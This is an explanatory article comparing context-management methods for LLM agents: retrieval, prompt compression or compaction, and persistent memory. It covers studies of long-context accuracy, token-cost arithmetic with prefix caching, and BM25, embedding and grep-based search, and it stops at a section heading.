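# Context management for LLM agents: retrieval, prompt compression and persistent memory compared

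## What does an agent's model see, and who chooses it?

Context management is the work of deciding which text a language model receives each time a program calls it. A model answers using the knowledge that training left in its weights and the text of the current call. The weights don't contain a company's design document or this morning's test log, so a person or program must put them into the call. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a short course from Claude's maker, Anthropic, attributes most wrong answers to missing, incorrect or low-quality context.

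Choosing what the model sees is hardest for agents. An agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop, carries out the actions the model outputs and feeds back the results. On a long task, it gathers more text than it can send to the model, or than its owner wants to pay for. Three kinds of methods reduce that text. Retrieval searches a store for passages that match a query, prompt compression shortens text the agent already has, and persistent memory carries notes from one session to the next.

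Engineers have called this work "context engineering" since mid-2025. Riley Goodside, an early prompt specialist, had used the phrase in January 2023 for the half of prompt engineering that involves selecting and preparing material. It caught on when Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommended it. The software developer Simon Willison collected their remarks on his blog on 27 June 2025 and expected the term to last, because most people had come to understand "prompt engineering" as a pretentious name for typing things into a chatbot. Martin's *Context Engineering*, published on 23 June, had already grouped the methods, and Anthropic adopted the term in its advice to developers that September.

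### Tokens, the window and the single call

A model receives text as a series of integers. Software first splits the text into tokens, most of them a word or part of a word, and replaces each with an integer that marks its place in the model's vocabulary. The model outputs more integers, which the software turns back into text. The splitting differs between models, so their token counts are only roughly comparable. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, uses more tokens for the same text than its predecessor.

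The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can handle in one call, including its reply. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation outgrows the window, the provider either rejects the request or, on newer Claude models, may accept it and cut the reply off at the limit (Anthropic, *Context windows*).

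The model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with every request, because the service is stateless by default. The program that makes the calls therefore decides what history the model sees. It can leave things out or insert replies that the model never gave.

Programs have recently lost some of their freedom to change what the model sees. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks, and the service rejects a request containing one of these blocks if the program has changed the instructions, the tools or any message that came before it.

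Some providers can now store the conversation themselves. With Anthropic's message threads, in beta since November 2026, a program sends only the new messages, and OpenAI has a similar option. This saves network traffic, but the stored history still goes to the model and takes up room in the window. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that it bills all earlier input tokens in the chain again, even when the program sends only a reference to them.

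### One pass through the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The first call to the model starts with a system message from OpenAI's server, followed by definitions of the tools the model may call, including one that runs shell commands, and general instructions for the model. Codex then adds a description of what it may do on the user's machine, any standing instructions the user has saved, the current working directory, and finally the user's request.

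The model cannot open a file itself, so it replies with a tool call, a structured request to run the command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the model's reasoning, the tool call and the tool result (here, the text of the file) to the list, and sends the whole list again. The model can now read the file and request the next action. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of a tool call. If the user replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed, a new turn begins, and its first call to the model contains everything from the previous turn plus that reply.

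The prompt grows with every step, and one turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Tool results account for much of that growth. Martin built a research agent whose search results pushed single runs past 500,000 tokens.

Little of this text comes from the user. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with illustrative token counts. Before the user types anything, the window holds 7,850 tokens, which include Anthropic's own instructions, the user's and the project's instruction files, and notes from earlier sessions. The user's request to fix a login bug adds 45 tokens. The model then requests four files, which add 6,900 tokens, and opening them makes Claude Code load two sets of coding rules that the team has tied to the files' folders. By the time the model reports the bug fixed, the conversation has reached about 19,700 tokens.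 The vendor and the team chose some of these in advance, but the largest share entered because the model requested it.

Growing a prompt by appending leaves its beginning unchanged, so the model's computation for that part can be reused. For each token it reads, a model computes internal vectors, called keys and values, which it uses when producing later tokens. The stored vectors are called the KV cache, and reusing them for the unchanged beginning of a prompt is called prefix caching. Providers bill the reused tokens at a fraction of the normal price (a twentieth on Claude Sonnet 5.5 since October 2026). *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI steers requests with the same opening tokens to the same machines, which makes cache reuse more likely.

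The match must be exact. An early version of Codex lost the cache just because it listed some of its tools in a varying order. For the same reason, when a method rewrites the middle of a prompt, the provider must recompute everything after the change, including unchanged messages.

### Agents that call agents

An agent (the parent) can also delegate part of its work to another agent (a sub-agent), which has its own context window. The text the parent writes for the sub-agent is the brief. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that in Claude Code, a sub-agent normally starts without the parent's conversation and works from the brief and some standing material. The exception is a fork, which starts with a full copy of the parent's context and so can also reuse the parent's cache.

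The "reader" is the model that answers or acts on the selected text. In most published experiments, it answers a user's question. In a system of agents, it may be a sub-agent that learns what the user wants only from its brief and the standing files. "Full context" is the baseline in which the reader gets the whole history or document.

### Three ways to choose

Suppose a coding agent is halfway through rewriting the login system of a web application. It needs the rule on how long login sessions last, which is somewhere in a long design document. File contents and test logs have nearly filled its context window. Last month, in another session with the agent, the lead developer decided that the application must never keep login tokens in the browser's local storage.

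Each of these problems needs a different family of methods. For the design document, the agent can use retrieval, which searches the document for passages about session length and puts the best ones in the prompt. For the overfull window, it can use prompt compression, which shortens a text by deleting tokens, rewriting the text or replacing it with learned vectors. When an agent compresses its own running history so that it can keep working, this is called compaction. A lighter variant, tool-result clearing, replaces old tool results with a short placeholder. Last month's decision is in neither the document nor the current history, so the agent can follow it only if someone wrote it down and the agent has a persistent memory, a store that it writes to and reads from across sessions.

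| | Retrieval | Prompt compression | Persistent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it select from? | A store outside the prompt, such as documents, code or web pages | Text already in the prompt, or about to enter it | Earlier sessions |
| Does the choice come before or after the need is clear? | After, since the query expresses the need | Before, in the case of compaction | Before, when the agent writes the note; sometimes again after, when it looks the note up |
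| Can the reader recover what the method left out? | Yes, by searching again | Only if the original survives elsewhere | Only if a record of the old session survives |
| Who chooses? | A search algorithm, or the agent through its own searches | A summarising model or a fixed rule | The agent or the user when writing; a fixed rule or a search when reading |

Timing matters most, because whoever selects before the need is clear has to guess. Retrieval is easiest, since the agent already knows that it wants the rule on session length. A program that compresses one document for one question can also look at the question first. Compaction is harder because the agent has not yet taken the steps that the summary must support. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that compaction can drop details that turn out to matter later, and advises developers to tune the summarising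 instruction first to keep everything relevant and only then to cut. The writer of a memory note has to guess furthest ahead, about a session that may be weeks away and may concern another task.

Whether an omission does lasting harm depends on what remains outside the context window. In Claude Code's simulated session, compaction replaces the conversation with a summary about an eighth as long, which removes the exact code the model had read. The agent can read the files again from disk, but a user's passing remark has no copy in the project. Retrieval leaves its store intact, but this helps only if the agent notices that something is missing. If a search returns a plausible but wrong passage about session length, the agent has no reason to search again.

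The model increasingly chooses what it sees. Many applications run one search before they call the model, which has to work with what the search returned. Anthropic contrasts this with a "just in time" approach, in which the agent keeps only light references, such as file paths and web links, and loads the contents when it needs them. The agent can then follow clues that a single search would miss, such as a file's name, size or folder. This approach is slower, and an agent without good tools or guidance can fill its context window with the results of fruitless searches.

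Compaction usually divides the choice between a developer, who sets the threshold for triggering it and writes the summarising instruction, and a model, which writes the summary. The coding agent Pi stores its summaries as plain text, so a user can read them and another model can continue from them (Earendil, *How Compaction Works in Pi*, 2026). Codex receives part of its compacted history from OpenAI's server in encrypted form, so users cannot check that part.

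Working systems combine retrieval, compression and persistent memory, and these methods overlap. For example, an agent with a large memory store needs retrieval to find the right note. Claude Code loads the project's instruction file at the start of a session, searches the code as it works, and compacts the conversation when the context window fills. It also keeps notes for later sessions and starts each new session by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first. After a compaction, it rereads the instruction file and the notes from disk.

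The lead developer's decision about login tokens therefore survives compaction word for word if it is in the instruction file or near the top of the notes. If the developer only repeated it in conversation, it is lost unless the summary includes it. Most sub-agents in Claude Code also load the instruction file, but a fresh sub-agent does not load the main session's notes, so a decision recorded only in the notes may never reach it unless the parent agent includes it in the brief.

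## Why not send the model everything?

Full context includes everything as long as the text fits, whereas any method that selects text can leave out something the model needs. A million-token window could hold the login project's design document, much of its source code and the day's test logs. The developer also doesn't need a search index, a summariser or a note-keeping system. A method that selects text therefore has to produce better answers than full context, or similar answers for less money.

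### Does a long input lower accuracy?

The best-known early evidence comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper that tested models on answering a question from several documents and on finding the value that belongs to a key. Greyling reports in *LLM Context Rot* that the models did best when the relevant text was at the beginning or end of the input, and considerably worse when it was in the middle of a long one. Models designed for long inputs had the same weakness.

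Later tests gave mixed results on whether models are less accurate with information in the middle of a prompt. In *Needle Threading* (2024), most models lost accuracy there as inputs grew, although GPT-4o and Jamba-1.5 Large made no mistakes on the simplest task. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) compared 11 positions and found no notable difference. *General Decision Models* (2026) found lower accuracy in the middle for all three models it tested, with inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The effect seems to depend on the task, so putting important text near the start or end of a prompt is still a sensible precaution.

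In July 2025, Chroma, which sells retrieval software, tested how 18 models handle longer inputs, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. In most tests, it hid one sentence (the "needle") in a long text (the "haystack") and asked a question that only the needle answered. Accuracy fell as the haystack grew, and it fell faster when the question and the needle were less alike in meaning. Chroma then added distractors, sentences that nearly answer the question. If the needle gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, a distractor might give the best tip from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drops were larger in longer haystacks. Models also did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences, a result it could not explain.

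One of Chroma's tests comes closer to what an agent faces. It used 306 questions about past conversations from LongMemEval, a benchmark for chat assistants. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better on the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, which often declined to answer when given the full history. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history did not give the dates of two events, although it did. However, Chroma built the short prompts from the benchmark's own labels and corrected them by hand. No retrieval system selects that well, so a real one would gain less on those models.

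Anthropic gives two reasons why longer contexts might hurt performance. A model relates every token to every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Training data also contains more short texts than long ones, so models get less training on connections between distant tokens. Anthropic expects precision to fall gradually as the context grows.

### Is it the length or the content?

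A longer prompt usually contains more misleading text as well as more tokens. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two. They split ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge into facts and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In a separate run, they checked that the model could still find both by asking it to recite them word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on the same set fell by 24.2%.

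Accuracy also fell when the filler was only whitespace, and even when the researchers hid the filler from the model's attention, so that only the distance between the facts and the question increased. Larger models were less affected. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 scored higher on mathematics than it did without the whitespace. Du and colleagues ran the recitation check only on Llama and Mistral, two small open models, so the evidence for a loss "despite perfect retrieval" comes only from those two.

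Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes Du and colleagues' experiment with hidden filler. Liu asked five small models for a secret code, such as the code of the river, that was stated in one sentence of a text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text around that sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu hid the neutral text from the model's attention, accuracy dropped to about half. Liu argues that hiding text leaves long gaps in the numbering of positions, which don't occur in training, and that Du and colleagues therefore measured the effect of the gaps. Accuracy fell furthest, to between 11% and 21%, when the surrounding sentences also stated codes. Most of that loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code.

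The arithmetic of attention suggests why. For each token it produces, a model scores the earlier tokens for relevance and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If the evidence has the score s and the other tokens have the scores t₁, t₂ and so on, the evidence receives the share

e^s / (e^s + e^t₁ + e^t₂ + …).

A thousand irrelevant tokens with low scores add little to the denominator, but a few near-copies of the evidence can halve the evidence's share. Liu measured this share in about 126,000 trials and found that it explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%.

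Liu's models have at most 3 billion parameters in this test, and the task is artificial. Added length also sometimes hurt performance. On general-knowledge questions, 4,096 tokens of visible whitespace cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it by less than two points. The dispute is therefore closer to settled for looking up facts than for reasoning with them.

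There is less evidence from larger models. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, wrote 483 questions and placed the right documents among similar ones that might match the topic but have the wrong person, year or figure. They conclude that telling such documents apart is a bigger obstacle than length. When they grew the collection from 64,000 to a million tokens, the score for answers from Gemini 3 Pro, which read all of it, fell only from 3.55 to 3.28 on a five-point scale. But each enlargement added both tokens and distractors, so we can't tell from these scores which caused the drop. Results fell steeply only for search systems, at sizes too large for any context window. On questions that need several documents, the best system found all of them 79% of the time in a collection of 512,000 tokens and 30% of the time in one of 326 million.

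*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) held length constant at roughly 20,000 tokens and varied only the distractors. Accuracy depended on which distractors the prompt contained, but more similar distractors did not always reduce it more. With the most similar names, accuracy returned to 100% for a Claude model and 98.3% for GPT-4.1.

The text that misleads an agent is probably left over from its own earlier work. The history of the login task may contain the same file before and after an edit, a test log from before the fix, and an early draft of the design document with a different session length. If Liu is right, removing the outdated draft helps the agent more than deleting a much longer but unrelated log.

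### How far has the problem shrunk?

Models have mostly stopped losing accuracy on inputs of moderate length when the task is to find a single stated fact. *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026) tested five models on inputs of 2,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, and all of them recalled 98% to 100% of the facts. Differences appeared on much longer inputs. The choice of prompt format made a difference of 11.7 points for Claude Sonnet 5 at 256,000 tokens and 20 points at 512,000, and 5 to 7 points for Gemini Flash at the same lengths.

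Models still make mistakes on harder lookups near a million tokens. The MRCR test plants several similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model for the answer to one of them, identified by its position. With eight similar requests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison from March. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. Newer models don't always do better on long inputs. Later scores collected by CodingFleet, a software vendor, put GPT-5.5 at 74% but Opus 4.7 at 32.2%, less than half its predecessor's score. On a simpler test with only one item to find, GPT-5.5 reached 96% and Gemini 3 reached 99% at a million tokens.

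These percentages deserve some caution. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that companies had used different versions of MRCR and of the needle test, so their published scores were not comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

Models have improved least on tasks that require more than a lookup. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and several open models on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well on the basic tasks, but all of them did much worse as the tasks became harder.

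*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on something closer to an agent's history. It simulated an agent that identifies a hidden item by querying tools and making guesses, then asked models questions about the resulting log. Some questions needed one detail from a tool result, while others needed every clue in the log. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, declined steeply beyond 256,000 tokens and scored below 30 and 40 out of 100, respectively, at a million. Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at two million. At most lengths, a Qwen3 model that read the whole log beat the same model with a memory system.

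The newest direct comparison favours letting the model read selected parts of a long document over sending it everything. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on seven benchmarks with long inputs. In one condition, the model received the whole input. In the other, it kept a short context and used command-line tools to read parts of the input from files. Reading selectively changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +40 points for Opus 4.5, and by between +1 and +30.9 points for GPT 5.6 Sol.

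Those gains reflect more than the harm of long inputs. Command-line tools can also count and filter, which helps with questions that ask for totals. Some inputs exceeded Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, so the model could not receive them in full.

Belcak and colleagues found that frequent compaction changed accuracy on long agent tasks by only a few points in either direction. But few of those runs built up a long history. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, half of GPT 5.6 Sol's runs with full history stayed within 18,000 tokens. Trimming a history that short can do little to improve accuracy, so whether to trim it depends on cost.

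### What does the full history cost?

An agent sends its whole history again at every step, so it pays for old text many times. Suppose it starts with S fixed tokens of instructions and tool definitions, and each call adds d tokens, made up of the model's reply and the tool result. The first call sends S tokens, the second S + d, and call number k sends S + (k − 1)d. Over n calls, the total input is

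nS + d · n(n − 1)/2.

With S = 10,000, d = 3,000 and n = 60, the fixed part comes to 600,000 tokens and the growing part to 5.31 million, for a total of 5.91 million. That is about 32 times the 187,000 tokens sent in the last call. Because the growing part increases with the square of n, a run of 120 calls takes 22.6 million tokens, nearly four times as many as a run of 60.

Prefix caching takes most of the sting out of this. An agent that only appends to its history pays the full price for each token just once. In the example, 187,000 tokens are new and 5.723 million are repeats. Belcak and colleagues list the prices of 29 September 2026 for a million tokens:

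| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | $4 | $0.40 | $20 |

Cached input is billed at a tenth of the normal price, so the run costs as much as 187,000 + 572,300 ≈ 759,000 full-price tokens. On Opus 4.5 that is $3.80, compared with $29.55 without a cache.

If the agent compacts once, after call 31, an extra call reads the history, which has reached 103,000 tokens, and writes a 5,000-token summary. Call 32 then starts from the fixed 10,000 tokens and the summary, and the history grows from there. Total input falls 41%, to 3.46 million tokens, but the bill falls only 32%, to the equivalent of about 519,000 full-price tokens. The bill falls less because nearly all the tokens that compaction removed were repeats at the cached price, while the summary is new text at the full price.

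Compaction saves less as cached input gets cheaper. The table compares cached input at a tenth of the normal input price with cached input at a twentieth, the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also includes a fortieth to show how the trend continues.

| Price of cached input, as a share of new input | Bill with full history (full-price tokens) | Bill with one compaction | Saving | Saving after paying for the summary's output |
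|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 759,000 | 519,000 | 32% | 28% |
| A twentieth | 473,000 | 355,000 | 25% | 20% |
| A fortieth | 330,000 | 274,000 | 17% | 9% |

The last column assumes that output costs five times as much as new input, as it does on Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. The 5,000-token summary then costs as much as 25,000 tokens of new input. The table leaves out the agent's ordinary replies. They cost about the same with and without compaction, so including them makes the relative saving smaller. For example, if each of the 60 calls writes 500 tokens and cached input costs a tenth as much as new input, the saving drops from 28% to 24%. A fee for writing to the cache, where a provider charges one, also reduces the relative saving, because the agent sends slightly more new tokens with compaction (192,000) than without it (187,000).

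The calculation also assumes that the provider always has the history in its cache, which understates the case for compaction. If the agent waits so long for a person or a slow test that the cache expires, the provider charges full price for the entire next prompt. At call 60, that would raise the charge from about 21,000 full-price tokens to 187,000.

The sum also assumes the same price per token at every prompt length. In March 2026, Willison noted that OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens and Google for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000, while Anthropic had no surcharge on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The 60-call run stays below both thresholds, but a 120-call run would end at 367,000 tokens, above both.

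The same gap between tokens and money appears in real bills. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Token Savings* that a Qwen model working on software issues with tool-result clearing used 57% as many tokens as it did without clearing, but cost 71% as much.

Retail prices also don't fully reflect what long contexts cost the provider. Belcak and colleagues rented graphics processors and measured how fast three open-weight models generated output. Each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with windows of 256,000 tokens as with windows of 16,000, even though the input was already cached. A company that runs its own models pays that difference directly. Users may also notice a longer wait. *Akashic* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI figures in which the wait for the first token grows from seconds at about 128,000 tokens to around a minute at a million.

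Compacting the context once saves money only if enough work is left. In the worked example, compacting costs about 31,000 full-price tokens up front, including the summary's output, and each later call carries 88,000 fewer cached tokens. If cached input is a tenth of the full price, the savings cover that cost by call 36. At a twentieth they cover it by call 39, and at a fortieth by call 46. If the agent finishes before then, sending everything would have cost less.

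## How does retrieval choose passages, and when does it miss?

Sending less text helps only if the selected text still contains what the model needs. Most retrieval systems descend from the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave the method its common name, RAG. The system used Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, another did the same for the question, and a search picked the passages whose vectors best matched the question's. A model then received the question and those passages and wrote the answer.

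On Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions people typed into Google, this system gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time. The best model that relied on its weights alone reached 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters and the RAG system's writing model had only 400 million. Lewis and colleagues trained the question network and the writing model together. Today's systems usually connect a ready-made embedding model to any language model instead, but they follow much the same steps.

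### From a store of text to a shortlist

The first step is chunking, or cutting documents into passages. Passage size matters because an embedding model condenses a text of any length into one vector of fixed size, and many such models ignore text beyond their input limit. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, a comparison of search methods on real code repositories. On Django, a Python web framework, an embedding model that read whole files scored 0.153 below plain word matching. When the researchers cut the files into passages of 1,000 characters and gave each file the score of its best passage, the embedding model scored 0.119 above word matching.

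These scores are differences in nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right files are nearer the top of the first ten search results. If there is only one right file, nDCG@10 is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth.

Short passages cause errors too. One paragraph of the login project's design document may set the session length and the next may exempt administrators, so an agent that retrieves only the first won't see the exemption. In code, splitting a file into passages can separate a method from its class, as Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*.

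Next, the embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Its training gives texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, vectors that point in similar directions. The program computes the passage vectors in advance. When a query arrives, it embeds the query and ranks the passages by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

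cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q · d is the inner product (multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results), and |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. Suppose the query is (3, 4), passage A is (4, 3) and passage B is (10, 0). The inner products are 24 for A and 30 for B, so B would rank first in a system that uses inner product, as Lewis and colleagues' system did. The cosines are 24/25 = 0.96 for A and 30/50 = 0.60 for B, so A ranks first, because cosine similarity ignores length and A points in almost the same direction as the query. Neither score measures whether the passage answers the question.

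Word matching needs no embedding model. BM25, the standard formula, adds up a score for every query word t that occurs in the passage:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ (1 − b + b · L/L̄))

In this formula, f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and L̄ is the average passage length. Common settings are k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. A widely used version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) for a store of N passages, n of which contain the word.

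Suppose the store has 1,000 passages. The word "session" occurs in 200 of them and the setting SESSION_TTL in two, so their IDF values are 1.61 and 5.99. In a passage of average length, one occurrence of a term adds its IDF to the score. Each further occurrence adds less, and the total for that term stays below 2.5 times its IDF. A passage that mentions SESSION_TTL once therefore scores 5.99, while one that only repeats "session" scores less than 4.02, however often the word appears. This makes BM25 good at finding names and error codes. But if the agent asks how long login sessions last, the sentence "Automatic logout after half an hour of inactivity" scores zero, because it shares no word with the question.

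BM25 handles long texts better than embedding models do, so comparing the two only on short passages can be unfair to BM25. On a set of issue descriptions, Xue and colleagues found that embedding search led by 0.121 when both methods scored short passages, but by only 0.034 when BM25 could score whole files.

Because the two methods miss different passages, many systems run both and merge the results. Reciprocal rank fusion merges them by rank, since the scores are on different scales (a cosine never exceeds 1, and a BM25 score has no fixed limit). A passage gets 1/(k + rank) points from each list, where k is usually 60, and the points are added. A passage that comes 1st in one list and 40th in the other gets 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264. A passage that comes 5th in both gets 2/65 = 0.0308, so it ranks higher.

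This outcome depends on the constant k. With k = 0, the first passage would win by 1.025 to 0.4. Setting k to 60 rewards agreement between the lists, sometimes too much. A passage that one method ranks first and the other misses scores 1/61 = 0.0164, which is less than the 2/120 = 0.0167 for a passage that both methods rank 60th. This is a problem because the point of running both methods is to find passages that one of them would miss.

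Fusion still does well on average. On 604 queries, Xue and colleagues measured 0.507 for BM25, 0.550 for embedding search and 0.609 for the two combined. On 539 other queries held out until the end, the figures were 0.432, 0.533 and 0.551. They also built about 30 programs to predict which method would suit each query. The best gained only 0.005 over fusing every time, while choosing the best method for every query would have gained 0.077.

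Some systems then rerank the shortlist with another model that reads the query and the candidate passages together. This lets the reranker compare a passage with the question directly, while an embedding model has to condense the passage before the query is known. The reranker must run again for every new query, so it is practical only for a short list of candidates. Reranking doesn't always help. On the 604 queries, a reranker that reordered the combined candidates scored 0.574, less than simple fusion.

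Finally, the program decides the order in which the model sees the passages. Most systems put the best match first. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation memory that selects passages by relevance but shows them in date order. Without the date order, accuracy fell by 7.7 points on questions about facts that had changed, and it did not fall significantly on any other type of question.

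### Why past conversations mislead similarity

Searching an agent's past conversations is harder than searching an encyclopedia, which mostly covers each topic in one place. A team may have settled on 30-minute login sessions in January, cut them to 15 minutes in March, and debated in May whether that was too short. All three conversations resemble a question about session length, and the similarity score doesn't reflect which one holds the current rule. If the team discussed the January figure several times, nearly identical passages from those discussions can fill the shortlist.

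Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed xMemory for this problem in *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory*. The system splits the history into events, extracts single facts and changes from each event, and groups related facts. When a query arrives, it favours relevant facts that add information its earlier picks lack. It adds the original messages only if they reduce the answering model's uncertainty, measured by the probabilities that model assigns to its output.

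The researchers tested xMemory on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long dialogues, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with a reference answer. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 36.5 when given the 20 most similar passages, 33.5 with the full history and 44.0 with xMemory. Plain similarity search needed to retrieve 10.8 blocks on average to cover the content words of the reference answer, while xMemory needed 5.7.

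The gap was widest on questions about time. With GPT-5 nano, plain similarity search scored 29.1 on these questions and xMemory scored 57.6. Four other memory systems that organise their notes quite differently scored 54 to 55 in the same test. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from processing the raw conversation before searching it, and only a little from xMemory's particular structure.

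### One search or many

The steps so far describe a single search before the program calls the model. In the "just in time" approach, the agent searches as it works, deciding when, what and how to retrieve (*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, 2026). In the login project, it might use grep, a command that lists every line matching a pattern, to look for "session". One result is SESSION_TTL in a settings file. Searching for that name leads to the code that reads the setting, where a comment points to a section of the design document.

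Agent-run search needs no index. Anthropic cites this as an advantage of Claude Code's file search, since an index goes out of date as the code changes. Anthropic also suggests that fetching some material in advance may suit fields where texts change less, such as law and finance.

Two experiments comparing an agent's own search with conventional retrieval had different results. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) compared a pipeline that fetched five passages once with an agent that searched the documents using text patterns and retried when a pattern failed. The agent did about as well without embeddings. In *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), where agents had to fill in missing functions in research code, the pass rate was 41.7% with embedding search and 36.1% when the agent led the retrieval.

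Most newer experiments let the agent search repeatedly with either embedding search or text search, so they compare the two methods rather than repeated searching with a single search. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with research questions in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) with questions about past conversations in *Is Grep All You Need?*, and Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues with questions about code. The table gives the share of correct answers.

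| Task | Models | Embedding search | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 research questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| 116 questions about past conversations | Five models, average of ten pairings of model and agent program | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| 720 questions about 15 Python projects | Three Gemini models and Qwen3-235B | 65.2% | 46.2% |

Li and colleagues found 176 research questions that only the text-search agent answered correctly and 76 that only the embedding agent did. In 142 of the 176, the embedding agent had found at least one of the documents it needed, and in 59 it had found all of them. Text search seems to have helped mainly with using documents rather than finding them, because an agent can search a file for an exact phrase and read the surrounding lines. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 nano, the text-search agent found only 28% of the relevant documents and the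 embedding agent found 57%, yet the text-search agent answered 73% of the questions correctly and the embedding agent 45%.

Text search became much less effective as the collection grew. When Li and colleagues enlarged it from 100,000 to 200,000 documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 39 to 87 tool calls per question, and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was down to 37.5%. Comparing the two agents is also not quite fair, because the text-search agent ran in Claude Code and the embedding agent ran in the benchmark's own program.

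Sen and colleagues show how much the program running the model can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep answered 93.1% of their questions correctly in a program they had written and 76.7% in Claude Code. Text search beat embedding search in all ten pairings when the results went straight into the context, but embedding search won in five when the program wrote the results to a file that the agent had to open. Their program started every run with 15 results from an embedding search, so its high scores with grep don't come from text search alone.

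The large gap on code questions is only partly due to the search method. On those questions, the text search ran in a sub-agent, and 41.8% of that system's failures arose when one agent handed work or results to the other. The gap also varied by model, from 5.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 49.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

Xue and colleagues gave the same coding agent one of four search setups (a shell with grep, a word index, an embedding index, or a program that chose between methods) and checked whether it edited exactly the right files. Over 96 tasks, success rates were within about four percentage points of each other. When they varied the model instead, on 30 of the tasks, success ranged from 3% to 30%. *ContextBench* (2026) found that an agent with only basic shell commands often gathered better context than agents with embedding or graph search.

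Companies that sell coding agents report benefits from adding embedding search that range from almost none to substantial. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that it cut time per task by 2%, with no change in quality. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in index, reports that its agent was 12.5% more accurate on questions about code with both embedding search and grep than with grep alone, with the largest gains on projects of 1,000 files or more.

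Weak models benefit most from embedding search because they don't have to guess the names used in the code. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) found that it helped small models find the right files at every stage of training. On one benchmark, however, embedding search's lead over grep shrank from 17 points before training to 3.8 points afterwards. An agent that searches well can therefore make up for much of a simple tool's weakness, at least in projects of ordinary size.

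### When the needed passage does not resemble the request

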